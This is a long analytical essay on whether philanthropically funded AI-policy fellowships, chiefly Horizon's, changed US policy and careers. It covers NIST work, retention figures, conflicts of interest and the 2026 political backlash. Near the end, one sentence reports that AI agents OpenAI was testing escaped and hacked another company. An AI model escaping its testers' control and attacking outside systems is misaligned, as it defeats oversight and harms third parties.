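NIST, part of the Commerce Department, publishes technical standards and guidance. After Biden's 2023 order, it set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Some of the fellows who Horizon says worked at Commerce may have been there, but Horizon doesn't say so.

Two NIST guides name people who worked on them, but neither identifies a contributor as a Horizon fellow. The *Generative AI Profile*, a July 2024 guide to managing the risks of systems such as chatbots, thanks NIST staff and guest researchers in a single list that doesn't show who paid them. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a March 2025 guide to attacks on AI systems, gives its authors' affiliations, including Northeastern University, a private company and the British and American AI institutes. Those affiliations don't prove who paid each person, since a fellow on loan to NIST could appear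 under NIST's name.

NIST would have published the first guide without a fellow, because Biden's order required it to write one within 270 days. A fellow could have changed only the contents, such as how much of the guide covered biological weapons compared with discrimination or false information.

The institute's draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models would be a better text to investigate, because it is closer to the concerns of safety-aligned funders. The institute published a first version in July 2024 and a second, with added material on chemical, biological and cyber risks, in January 2025. A researcher could compare the two and ask who suggested the additions, but any of them could easily have come from the companies, academics and advocacy groups that commented on the first draft. NIST therefore doesn't provide a second documented case of a fellow's influence.

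The institute has a better-documented link to Open Philanthropy, though it isn't a fellowship. In April 2024 Commerce named Paul Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had received grants from Open Philanthropy. Commerce announced that he would design and run tests of advanced models, so he had more direct influence over that work than a fellow normally would. The grants may have helped him become a plausible candidate, but he was also one of the best-known researchers in the field, and the government might well have chosen him anyway.

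### What survived the change of president

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Only some of the work that agencies had done under it or alongside it lasted.

| Work under Biden | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule on chips and model weights | Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it |
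| Chip export controls of 2022 and 2023 | The system of licences stayed, but the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy more powerful chips |
| AI Safety Institute | Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and gave it more focus on national security and competition |
| White House rules for agencies' own use of AI | The budget office replaced them in April 2025, but kept chief AI officers, public lists of AI uses and extra checks on high-impact systems |
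| Energy's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies | The department reorganised its AI work, which now belongs to the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps |

A fellow who spent a year on the diffusion rule would have changed almost nothing that companies had to do, even if BIS had adopted every suggestion. It makes sense to judge agency work by how long a provision lasts as well as by whether it takes effect. A rule with a 50% chance of taking effect and then lasting six months can be expected to do less than one with a 25% chance of taking effect and then lasting four years.

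Organisations and technical skills seem to have lasted better. CAISI still has voluntary agreements with leading AI developers, and it has tested foreign models such as DeepSeek V4. It could still be using test software that a fellow wrote for the old institute, even though the order that prompted the work is gone. There is no public evidence of this, but NIST's test code and the names attached to it would be worth checking.

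Congress also gave the centre some protection. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported, while the 2026 funding package was still before Congress, that it set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's existing work on measuring AI and allowed up to $10 million for CAISI. A free expert would be a noticeable addition to a centre of that size, since an ordinary Horizon fellow's $130,000 base salary equals 1.3 percent of CAISI's maximum.

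CAISI's future remains uncertain despite the funding. By mid-2026 there were reports that some of its testing might move to the National Security Agency, which does much of its work in secret. OpenAI and others in the industry wanted the testing to stay in a civilian agency. If it does move, CAISI's methods might survive there, but outsiders would find it even harder to trace a fellow's contribution.

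### What the workforce cuts did to the counterfactual

Federal employment fell 9.9 percent, from 2,313,216 in September 2024 to 2,084,618 in January 2026, according to Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On* (2026). Trump froze hiring on his first day in office. About 154,000 employees then accepted deferred resignation offers, and agencies laid off many others, starting with probationary employees, most of whom had been in their jobs for less than a year or two. A former Horizon fellow who had taken a permanent agency job in 2024 was therefore at greater risk of being laid off than a long-serving colleague.

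The cuts also removed some of the people who might have done a fellow's work. In early 2025 the administration ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which had brought people with advanced degrees into agencies on the government's payroll. It also closed 18F, a team of government technologists who helped agencies with software. An agency that lost its AI specialist that spring would have struggled to hire another, so a fellow paid by an outside funder became more valuable to any agency that could still take one.

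The displacement formula gives a rough estimate of this effect. In the earlier example, with a 40 percent chance of no replacement, the fellow's contribution was 0.064 before allowing for whether the provision takes effect. If the freeze raised that chance to 80 percent, the contribution would rise by 38 percent to 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.088.

But the freeze and layoffs could also have prevented placements. With these numbers, if agencies cancelled more than about 27 percent of placements, the loss would outweigh the gain from fewer replacements. Fellows might also have achieved less if the supervisor who requested them had resigned, or if the remaining staff were too busy to read their memos.

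CISA, one of the first hosts, lost about a third of its staff in roughly a year and by mid-2026 was on its third acting director. Under the new executive order, it was also supposed to help design the classified test of AI models, issue directives on cyber defence to civilian agencies, and help others get access to security tools. An AI specialist there would have had plenty of work that few colleagues could do. Horizon says that some agencies with important roles under the order have at most "a small handful" of full-time staff working on AI. In an office with four such specialists, one fellow would increase their number by a quarter. Horizon was recruiting when it wrote this, so it had an interest in describing a shortage, but CISA's staff losses make the description believable.

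It is much less clear what happened to the fellows who were in agencies when the cuts began. Horizon has not published how many of them finished their terms, moved elsewhere or had their placements cancelled. One small clue is that a fellow in the 2025 class was due to start that June at the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, before moving to an executive-branch office, according to a Georgetown University alumni profile. The profile doesn't give a reason for the arrangement, which may have been a way round the hiring freeze or, equally, a way to use the months before a security clearance came through.

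Fellows still had a route into federal agencies. In a job advert, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said it planned to place 35 fellows in 2026, its largest class so far, but didn't say how many would go to agencies. An undated Horizon listing names the "Department of War", the White House and Commerce as past hosts. The listing must date from after September 2025, when the Trump administration began using that name for the Pentagon, but some or all of the placements may have been under Biden. Horizon runs a separate fellowship for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science.

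Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship is better evidence of current demand. Applications closed on 22 July 2026, according to Opportunity Desk, and Horizon would be unlikely to launch a programme solely for executive-branch offices if it expected every agency to refuse. However, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that two months later the administration was publicly casting effective altruists as the enemy. Horizon's main donor has identified with effective altruism, so a political appointee might have become more reluctant to approve a Horizon fellow.

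Agencies were also getting new alternatives to philanthropically funded fellows. The government's Tech Force was recruiting about 1,000 technologists for fixed terms, including some for AI security work, and the memorandum on national security called for a reserve of outside AI experts whom agencies could draw on. If these programmes fill their places, the chance of finding a replacement for a fellow will rise again, and more of the replacements will be people the government chose and paid.

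Fellows will be less help in the most secret work, because clearance for the National Security Agency can take a year or more, about as long as a typical fellowship. An agency that needs someone for that work immediately has to find an expert who is already cleared, whether Horizon or the government pays the salary.

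## Does the larger effect come from the jobs fellows take afterwards?

Few fellows see a bill become law within twelve months, so supporters of fellowships often point to what fellows do next. A former fellow with a permanent job in a Senate office can work on AI for years and may eventually hire and train others. After two years as a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, Hazell (2025) argued more generally in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* that even a three-month programme can change someone's career at modest cost. He advised donors with less than $250,000 to give it to Horizon.

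In the comments, another person who had recommended Horizon to donors wrote that fellows' publications are a poor measure of the programme. The commenter preferred to judge it by where fellows "wind up shortly after the program" and how good they are, but conceded that there was little shareable information about their quality. Michael Dickens, who was sceptical of Horizon, agreed that its fellows were talented and got important jobs. He doubted that they would use those jobs to reduce catastrophic risks, and a list of job titles can't show whether they do.

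TechCongress has a narrower aim. It wants offices to create permanent posts for technology specialists. Shorr explained in *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* that, for the program, the clearest success is when the host office hires a fellow permanently.

### Where fellows went

| Programme and date | Fellows who stayed | Out of | What counts as staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress, 2018 | 2 | 13 hosted, of whom 6 were still serving | Permanent job in the host office |
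| TechCongress, December 2025 | 35 | 130 placed | Full-time job in Congress |
| TechCongress, February 2026 | Two-thirds | Not given | Public service or a nonprofit |
| Horizon, undated (Founders Pledge) | 100% | Fellows who had finished, number not given | Policy or public service |
| Horizon, 2025 | More than 90% | "Dozens of alumni" | Full-time role in policy or government |
| Horizon, July 2026 | Over 90% | Not given | Full-time role in policy or government |

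FedScoop's *Tech fellows provide value for members of Congress* gives the 2018 total of 13 fellows. Only seven of them had finished, so two hires is a rate of 29 percent. The 35 former fellows that TechCongress reported in 2025 are 27 percent of everyone it had placed. Congress therefore seems to have kept hiring former fellows at about the same rate while the programme grew tenfold, although the later figure also includes people hired by offices that hadn't hosted them. TechCongress describes all 35 as serving in Congress, but it reached that number by adding five new hires to the 30 who had already moved into such jobs, some of whom have probably left since.

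The five new hires went to Senator Cynthia Lummis, Representatives Jan Schakowsky and John McGuire, the Senate's homeland security committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Two of the five have portfolios that explicitly include AI. TechCongress didn't give the size of the 2025 class in its announcement, but if that class was about as large as the 2026 class, roughly a third of its fellows got permanent jobs in Congress.

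The two-thirds figure, which Travis Moore gave to Roll Call, covers a wide range of careers. One fellow from the House Speaker's office shaped AI policy at the Commerce Department, then spent 2025 helping to start a nonprofit that tries to make government more effective. Both jobs would count toward it. Another fellow, who had worked for the Foundation for American Innovation before joining a Senate committee, would have counted just by going back to the foundation. TechCongress wouldn't necessarily consider the remaining third failures, because it also wants people in industry who understand government.

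The figures for the Horizon Institute for Public Service are higher, but its definition is broad too. Founders Pledge reported that every Horizon fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service "thus far". In its call for the 2026 class, Horizon claimed more than 90 percent, and it repeated that figure in the 2027 call, which Binghamton University reposted. A few fellows may have left after the Founders Pledge report, or Horizon may have counted differently. Horizon doesn't say in either call how long after the fellowship it checked.

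"Policy" presumably includes think tanks, since Horizon places fellows there. It could also include a lobbying job at an AI company, and a retention figure that includes lobbyists is a poor measure of how much expertise government gained. In 2021 Moore asked the House to apply its staff ethics rules to former fellows, including a one-year ban on lobbying the office where they had served.

In its review of 2025, which Longterm Wiki quotes, Horizon also wrote that its programmes had "made possible" the moves of over 150 people into technology policy. That number covers all of Horizon's programmes, not just the fellowship. "Made possible" also implies that these people wouldn't have moved without Horizon, which no retention figure can establish.

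### Why staying is not the same as an effect

People who apply to spend a year in government usually want to work there already. Programmes then choose the most promising applicants, who would have had the best chance of getting a policy job on their own. So even a retention rate of 90 percent would not show that a fellowship had changed anyone's career.

In the government's own Presidential Management Fellows programme, which closed in 2025, 87 percent of fellows took a permanent or fixed-term government post after finishing, according to *Congressional Letter*, an appeal on the programme's behalf. But *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) estimated a much smaller effect than that figure suggests for this programme and three others combined.

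Linos and her co-authors compared fellows with finalists who didn't become fellows. The data covered 2,141 people in 17 cohorts and came from public professional profiles, so the results didn't depend on who answered a survey. The analysis used up to ten years of each person's earlier education and employment to adjust for existing differences between the two groups. In the year after the programme, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap shrank over time but was still detectable eight years after the fellowship began.

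If the effect was the same for the Presidential Management Fellows alone, about 57 of every 87 who stayed would have worked in government anyway. The other 30, about a third, would not have. Linos told Harvard Kennedy School that the obstacle for young people seems to be access rather than motivation. Federal hiring takes 98 days on average, more than twice as long as in the private sector. A fellowship lets someone apply once and be considered for several positions.

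Horizon's effect could be larger or smaller than that of the four programmes in the study, none of which specialises in AI. It could be larger because, without a fellowship, industry pay might keep more AI specialists out of government. But people Horizon turns down can apply to TechCongress, AAAS or a think tank that works on AI, which could make its effect smaller. Agencies were also hiring more freely in most of the years the study covers than they have since 2025.

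A fellowship's benefit is the difference between the value of the government job and the value of the work the fellow would otherwise have done. About 57 percent of the finalists worked in government at some point in the following years. They were more likely than fellows to work in education or academia (by 12 percentage points), professional services such as consulting or law (7 points), and elsewhere in the private sector (6 points). An AI specialist who didn't get a fellowship might have tested models at a company or written a think tank paper that a Senate aide later used.

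### A retention calculation

Suppose 80 percent of a programme's fellows are working in policy two years after they finish. This is lower than Horizon's figure but close to Clay's estimate in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* for nine other fellowships, most of them for researchers. Clay judged from 647 online profiles that around 80 percent of alumni still worked in AI safety, but he had no formal definition of such work and warned that the result was only a rough indication.

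If 50 percent of comparable applicants whom the programme turned down also work in policy by then (an invented figure), about 50 of every 100 fellows would have been there anyway. Since 80 stayed, the programme accounts for at most 30, unless it also helped the people it rejected, for example through Horizon's free career guides. The programme's true contribution is probably lower, because it chose the people it thought strongest, and more than half of them might have succeeded without it.

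| Fellows in policy | Rejected applicants in policy | Most the programme can account for |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90% | 70% | 20 points |

Raising the retention rate for fellows from 80 to 90 percent adds only 10 points to the estimated effect, while varying the rate for rejected applicants across its plausible range changes the estimate by 40 points. Programmes publish the rate for fellows but not the rate for rejected applicants.

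An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety talent programmes in 2026, including Horizon's fellowship, found that none had published a comparison of participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them had asked participants about it. Only two published the response rate for the survey behind their results. Most of the programmes score applicants and keep their contact details, so they already have much of what they would need for a comparison.

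The head of another programme, MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, replied that its main aim is to get people into the field sooner. If an alumnus would otherwise have entered two years later, that is a gain, but a simple count of who ends up in the field wouldn't show it. He also objected to choosing fellows at random, because mentors volunteer their time and want to work with the strongest people. Both points are reasonable, but neither rules out a study of past applicants. The auditor answered that the time to a first job is easy to measure, and that looking up what earlier applicants did next wouldn't change who gets in.

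Other commenters pointed out that a fellowship saves employers the work of finding and assessing candidates. This helps a congressional office that has no one who can assess an engineer, even if the engineer would have found a policy job elsewhere.

### Comparing fellows with near misses

Horizon could replace the assumed 50 percent with an estimate by comparing the fellows it only just accepted with the applicants it only just rejected. Scores on work tests and interviews are imprecise, so people just above and just below the cutoff are often about equally good. If many more of the accepted group are working in government 18 months later, the fellowship is probably the reason. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

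Horizon would first need to define the outcome it will measure, preferably in public and before looking at any results. "Full-time work on AI in Congress or a federal agency" would be more informative than "policy". Researchers could then check jobs on professional profiles and congressional payrolls without knowing who had been a fellow. Applicants gave Horizon their details to apply for a job, so it should get their consent or at least remove names before anyone analyses the data. Rejected applicants who found a substitute, such as a TechCongress fellowship, should stay in the analysis, as in the comparison of offices.

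With about 80 past placements and 35 more planned for 2026, Horizon could detect a large effect but not a small one. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference between 80 and 50 percent takes about 39 people in each group, while detecting a difference between 80 and 70 percent takes about 290. Restricting the study to people close to the cutoff would shrink the sample further. Horizon and TechCongress could pool their applicants to enlarge it, but they would learn less about either programme.

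The result would describe the last few people accepted rather than the best ones. Someone who runs a similar programme objected that it exists mainly for its top two or three participants, who have no close match among the rejected applicants. The auditor answered that outstanding people are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make more difference to those near the cutoff. Either view could be true of Horizon. A donor deciding whether to fund ten more places would mostly want to know about people near the cutoff anyway.

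### What fellows say about their own plans

Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former Horizon fellows. All felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue. This is better evidence than a retention rate because it is at least about what the programme changed. But the fellows were already interested enough to apply before Horizon accepted them, and Founders Pledge doesn't explain how it chose whom to interview. Founders Pledge also judged it too early to be confident about the effect on careers.

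People tend to give a lot of credit to the programme that gave them their first chance. Hazell says he largely owes his start in AI safety to a fellowship, and he may be right, but he can't observe what he would have done otherwise. "It influenced my decision" is also a weaker claim than "I would have stayed at my company without the fellowship". Fellows could make the stronger claim credible with details, such as a job offer they turned down or a year of failed applications to federal agencies.

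The Horizon Institute for Public Service could better estimate what its fellows would have done without the fellowship by asking all applicants, before selecting any, what they will do if rejected. It could then check what the rejected applicants did. If most of those who expected to stay in industry were working in government two years later, Horizon should discount similar statements from its fellows. One of its job adverts mentions surveys of fellows and hiring managers, so Horizon could also ask employers who else they considered for each job.

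### Is the career worth more than the placement?

The displacement formula gives a rough answer. In the earlier invented example, the placement contributed 0.064 before allowing for whether the provision takes effect.

Suppose a fellow works in government for five years after the fellowship, with one such provision a year and the same chances of changing it. The office has money for a permanent post and will normally fill it, so the chance of no replacement is now close to zero. Each year, the former fellow adds the difference between their chance of changing the provision and a replacement's, or 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04. This comes to 0.20 over five years, but the programme changed the careers of 30 percent of fellows, so at most 0.06 is due to it. Under these assumptions, the later career has almost exactly the same expected effect as the placement.

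A ten-year career would double the 0.06, and seniority could increase it further, since senior aides have more say over which bills move. If the programme accounts for only 10 points of retention, the figure would fall to 0.02. It would rise to 0.15 if the office created the post because of the fellow and would otherwise have hired nobody, which is what TechCongress hopes for. TechCongress hasn't published how many of the 35 jobs in Congress were new posts rather than existing ones that someone else would have filled.

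## Did the funders' priorities travel with the fellows, and what did the controversy cost?

Former fellows' beliefs matter more the longer they stay in government. A donor that wanted a fellowship to spread its priorities could choose fellows who already shared those priorities, place fellows in particular offices, or tell them what to work on. There is fairly good evidence that Open Philanthropy looked for like-minded people in the early years. There is limited evidence that anyone steered fellows toward particular offices, and no published evidence that a funder directed a fellow's work.

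### Who gets chosen

When Open Philanthropy recruited the first class, it wrote in *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* that it wanted more people working where US policy meets its "longtermism-motivated work", especially on AI and biosecurity. Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations should be a top moral priority. The organisers told applicants that they would look for technical expertise, an aptitude for policy work and sufficient alignment with Open Philanthropy's priorities.

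*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* quotes a more guarded document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. Open Philanthropy was open to people who shared its interest in worldwide catastrophes and the long-term effects of technology, but it valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. These statements are compatible, because someone can be interested in pandemics or very powerful AI without expecting either to end civilisation. Still, a programme that invites people with that interest will probably attract more than its share of people who do expect it.

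By October 2023, Horizon's fellowship page no longer included the wording about shared interests. Both organisations denied screening applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, told Politico that Horizon's founders had at first run the programme as consultants. Even then, he said, Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows".

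That may be true, but the consultants were recruiting for a programme whose purpose Open Philanthropy had already announced. Open Philanthropy also made grants directly to individual fellows in the 2022 class and called them "our fellows" when it introduced them. According to the Washington Examiner, Remco Zwetsloot and Horizon's senior director for programmes had both worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy largely funded. Jason Matheny, who founded that centre, once sat on Horizon's advisory board. People with this background would have known what Open Philanthropy cared about without being told.

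Applicants also select themselves. Many members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, worry about AI, and the movement's opportunities board listed the 2026 Horizon fellowship under "Global catastrophic risks". But Horizon's adverts now also reach many people outside the movement, so later classes are probably more varied than the first. Binghamton University's careers service posted the call for the 2027 class, and La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026) invited public affairs students in Wisconsin to apply for the part-time programme, listing a passion for public service among the qualifications.

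Some fellows have published essays that criticise apocalyptic arguments about AI and oppose overly burdensome regulation, the Washington Examiner reports. The article doesn't specify how many, or whether they wrote the essays during their fellowships. The essays show that applicants didn't all have to agree with Open Philanthropy, but fellows could still lean toward its views overall. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 percent of AI specialists who want government jobs favour strict rules for advanced AI, and 60 percent of fellows do. Two in five fellows wouldn't favour strict rules, but an office that took a fellow would still be twice as likely to get someone who did as an office that hired from the wider pool. An anonymous survey of fellows and rejected applicants would show whether such a gap exists.

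### Where fellows go and who directs them

The Washington Examiner counted 15 congressional placements in late 2025, nine in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones. If a coin toss decided each placement, Republican offices would get nine or more about 30 percent of the time, so the count shows no clear preference for either party. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has also taken Horizon fellows.

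But a donor who wants AI laws needs votes from both parties, and so would want fellows in both parties' offices. The share of fellows who work in offices that write AI policy would be more revealing. Most of the congressional hosts that Politico named in 2023 had a significant role in AI policy, but Politico was looking for such offices, and AI specialists would want to work in them anyway.

Zwetsloot denies that Horizon directs fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy likewise said in its original programme description that fellows would work at "their chosen host organization". But Horizon does introduce fellows to offices, and it doesn't publish which ones it suggests. If it introduced every AI specialist to the Commerce Committee and none to the Agriculture Committee, it would influence where they went without directing them to a particular office. Researchers could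 test for this by comparing Horizon's introductions with the offices fellows approached on their own.

The funders' priorities could also reach government through the think tank placements. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress or an agency. In 2022 Open Philanthropy also funded some of the host organisations. A fellow could therefore spend a year writing papers at an institute that the same donor supports, then use them to advise a senator. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it has complete discretion over its research, and Heritage's involvement suggests the hosts don't all share an outlook.

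The host offices say they are in charge once fellows start work. Senator Heinrich's spokesperson told Politico that the senator "is the decider of the policy". The House Science Committee's spokesperson said a fellow advanced the committee's priorities, starting with innovation and American competitiveness. These replies are weak evidence because offices would be unlikely to admit that a donor was directing their staff.

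The range of fellows' work is better evidence. Zwetsloot mentioned fellows who had worked on auditing AI tools for equity, on technology infrastructure in Africa and on biotechnology research in Russia. Another helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks. A donor directing fellows to prevent an AI catastrophe would hardly have chosen most of these projects. But Zwetsloot picked the examples, and they don't show what the other fellows did.

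Fellows might also try to please the donor without being asked. Horizon pays for a second year if the fellow and the office want one, and some fellows may hope to work later at a think tank that Open Philanthropy supports. Nobody has reported Horizon refusing a second year because of a fellow's views.

### Is there a conflict of interest?

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thinks fellows should be barred from working on any issue in which their funder has a specific policy interest. He also told Politico that they shouldn't draft laws or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers could conceivably benefit. In his view, Horizon's programme amounted to the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress".

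The financial links behind this criticism were real. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Dustin Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in 2021, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Levine replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an investment, and that the official on Anthropic's board had no financial interest in the company. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares back into philanthropy. These answers make personal greed an unlikely motive. But if Anthropic became more valuable, Moskovitz's philanthropies would still have more money to spend.

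Stretton inaccurately described the fellows as industry staffers. Open Philanthropy isn't an AI company, and the fellow who went from OpenAI to Senator Blumenthal's office no longer worked for OpenAI. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of those companies because of what they saw there.

It is also unclear whether the rules that Open Philanthropy's grantees favoured would have benefited the big AI companies. Levine argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller competitors. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, predicted that licensing would entrench the leading companies because few others could meet the requirements. The effect depends on the rule's design. A testing rule that covers only the most expensive models mostly affects rich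 companies, but a licence that every newcomer must get could protect those companies from competition. The companies close to Open Philanthropy also disagreed about licensing. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it in 2023 because it looked "like picking winners", while OpenAI's Sam Altman supported it.

The replies are much weaker on policy interests. Open Philanthropy classified its grant for the 2022 class under biosecurity and "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so it had a declared interest in subjects the fellows worked on, whether or not anyone made money. Levine said that it also funds people who don't share its concerns, and both he and Zwetsloot pointed out that TechCongress and AAAS place fellows too. Those other programs make the arrangement normal in Washington, but they don't remove the conflict of interest.

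Horizon's donors don't all have the same goal. Founders Pledge argues that the government will regulate AI more regardless, and that what matters is how well it writes the rules. A donor can want competent staff without wanting a particular law. But Stretton's rule would apply to Open Philanthropy's money whichever of these it wanted, and also to AAAS's AI fellows, whose funders included Microsoft and OpenAI. Applied strictly, the rule would keep most outside AI specialists away from AI bills and leave some aides relying on lobbyists again. Someone could accept that Open Philanthropy has a conflict of interest and still think that Stretton's remedy would do more harm than good.

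David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, proposed a milder one: "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He suspected that Open Philanthropy was using Horizon to hide its connection to the fellows. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC paying for congressional foreign policy experts through a foundation that looked independent.

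Open Philanthropy had published the names, hosts and total cost of the first class of fellows, and Politico learned from Horizon's website that Blumenthal's fellow had worked at OpenAI. Both organisations were less open about later funding. Zwetsloot didn't answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine wouldn't say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant.

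It has since become harder to tell who is paying. Much of Horizon's 2024 income came through donor-advised funds, and the Washington Examiner reports that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which also passes on other people's gifts, has given Horizon millions of dollars. Horizon says its donors span the ideological spectrum, but outsiders can't check this while the largest ones are anonymous. Horizon's independence from Open Philanthropy makes direct control of fellows less likely, but it also lets an office truthfully name Horizon as the sponsor without revealing where the money came from. Horizon could answer most of Skaggs's criticism by naming its major donors, with their permission, and Congress wouldn't have to change any rules.

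### Did fellows draw attention away from present harms?

Raji, who had attended the first of the Senate's AI forums in September 2023, had a broader complaint. She told Politico that the focus on speculative dangers was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared that lawmakers would neglect biased AI systems, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and adopt "fundamentally inappropriate" policies.

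Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worried about how little time Congress gives to technology. He thought that if lawmakers dealt with AI only once before moving on, focusing on hypothetical disasters might leave people unprotected from systems already in use. He also asked what evidence supported predictions of catastrophe and how likely they were to come true. He compared Open Philanthropy's network to the one Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had built in Washington by paying for people in influential positions.

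RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. That is true of a large think tank, but less so of a Senate office with one technology aide. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and lets fellows and their hosts set the agenda. This doesn't answer Venkatasubramanian's concern about attention, because fellows who are free to choose may all choose the same subject.

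Congress's record only partly supports the two critics. The Senate forums also covered jobs, elections and copyright. Congress passed no licensing law, but it did pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which dealt with a present harm. It might still have passed more protections against biased AI if nobody had talked about extinction. A researcher would need evidence to blame a fellow for that, such as a discrimination bill that an office dropped so that its staff could work on catastrophic risk.

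Both critics were mostly talking about a wider network that included the fellows, RAND, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and senior officials. Even if Horizon had never placed anyone, RAND's researchers could still have testified and sent licensing proposals to congressional staff. Raji called the people in this network "homogenous in their ideology", but that description doesn't fit the fellows who wrote against heavy regulation.

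### From Politico to the White House memo

Politico's October 2023 article seems to have done Horizon little harm on Capitol Hill. The Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its Horizon fellow full time. Senator Rounds comes closest to being a host Horizon lost. He had a Horizon fellow in 2023 and TechCongress fellows in 2025 and 2026. His office may have switched because of the article, or it may just have preferred a TechCongress candidate. Senator Banks, another Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow after the article appeared.

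The Washington Examiner then presented the fellowships as a success for effective altruism in an article on Horizon dated 6 November 2025. Its *effective altruism* page also lists an article from eight days later about tech donors who pay for a media fellowship. Horizon went on to plan its largest class so far for 2026.

The attacks of September 2026 were much louder, but they began with events at two AI companies. In July OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped and hacked another company. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that its researchers believed AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, traces the administration's anger to these events (Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump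 contra el altruismo eficaz*).

DataRepublican, a blogger hostile to the movement, gives a similar account in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*. The blogger writes that right-wing users of X suspected Coxon's post was part of a campaign, began tracing the funding of AI safety groups, and soon settled on effective altruism as the common link. Neither Singer nor DataRepublican starts the story with congressional fellows. The two disagree about nearly everything else, so their agreement on what set off the attacks is fairly convincing.

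Officials quickly took up the theme. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that one of its under secretaries called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks accused groups linked to the movement of forming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted stricter regulation.

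The following week, a memo attacking effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that it was written by a Trump political adviser who doesn't work there. Some later coverage called it a White House memo, which makes it sound more official than it was. The adviser wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to its interest in animal welfare. The memo names Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who built the network, and has a section on its ties to Anthropic. "Pipeline" could include fellowships, but the passages that Curi and Caputo quote are about Amodei, his company and the movement's values, not staff in government offices.

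The fellowships were probably at most a minor cause of the backlash. Without them, the administration would still have had Amodei's essay, Coxon's resignation and the movement's links to Anthropic to attack. Earlier coverage of Horizon may have made it easier to portray the movement as an organised network, but critics could have made that case by pointing to the other AI groups that Open Philanthropy funded.

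### What did it cost?

The published accounts of the campaign mention no office that dropped a fellow, no new rule in either chamber and no inquiry into Horizon. This is only moderately reassuring, because an office that decided not to take a fellow would have no reason to announce it.

A climate fellowship shows what more serious damage could look like. Michael Bloomberg backed the State Energy and Environmental Impact Center at New York University, which placed paid fellows in the offices of Democratic state attorneys general. Catenacci (2026) reports in *Bloomberg-Backed Climate Group Paying Salaries of Democratic State AG Officials*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, that the centre closed in late August 2026 while Congress was scrutinising its funding and operations. The timing doesn't prove that the scrutiny caused the closure. The centre was also an easier target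 than Horizon, since it served one party and its host offices were suing oil companies. Horizon's placements with Republicans may give it some protection.

Most signs of healthy demand for Horizon's fellows in 2026 date from before the September campaign against it. Applications for its AI Rapid Response Fellowship closed in July, and applications for the 2027 class closed on 30 August, nine days before Coxon resigned. These signs show that the 2023 and 2025 articles hadn't put Horizon out of business, but not how the September campaign affected it.

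The Pentagon is probably the host most likely to turn fellows away. It has hosted Horizon fellows since the first class, but its officials are now attacking effective altruism. Republican offices in Congress may also turn them away. If they all did, Horizon would lose 60 percent of its congressional placements, if past placements are a fair guide. It could send some of those fellows to Democrats, who will control both chambers from January, but it would have less influence over bills that need support from both parties.

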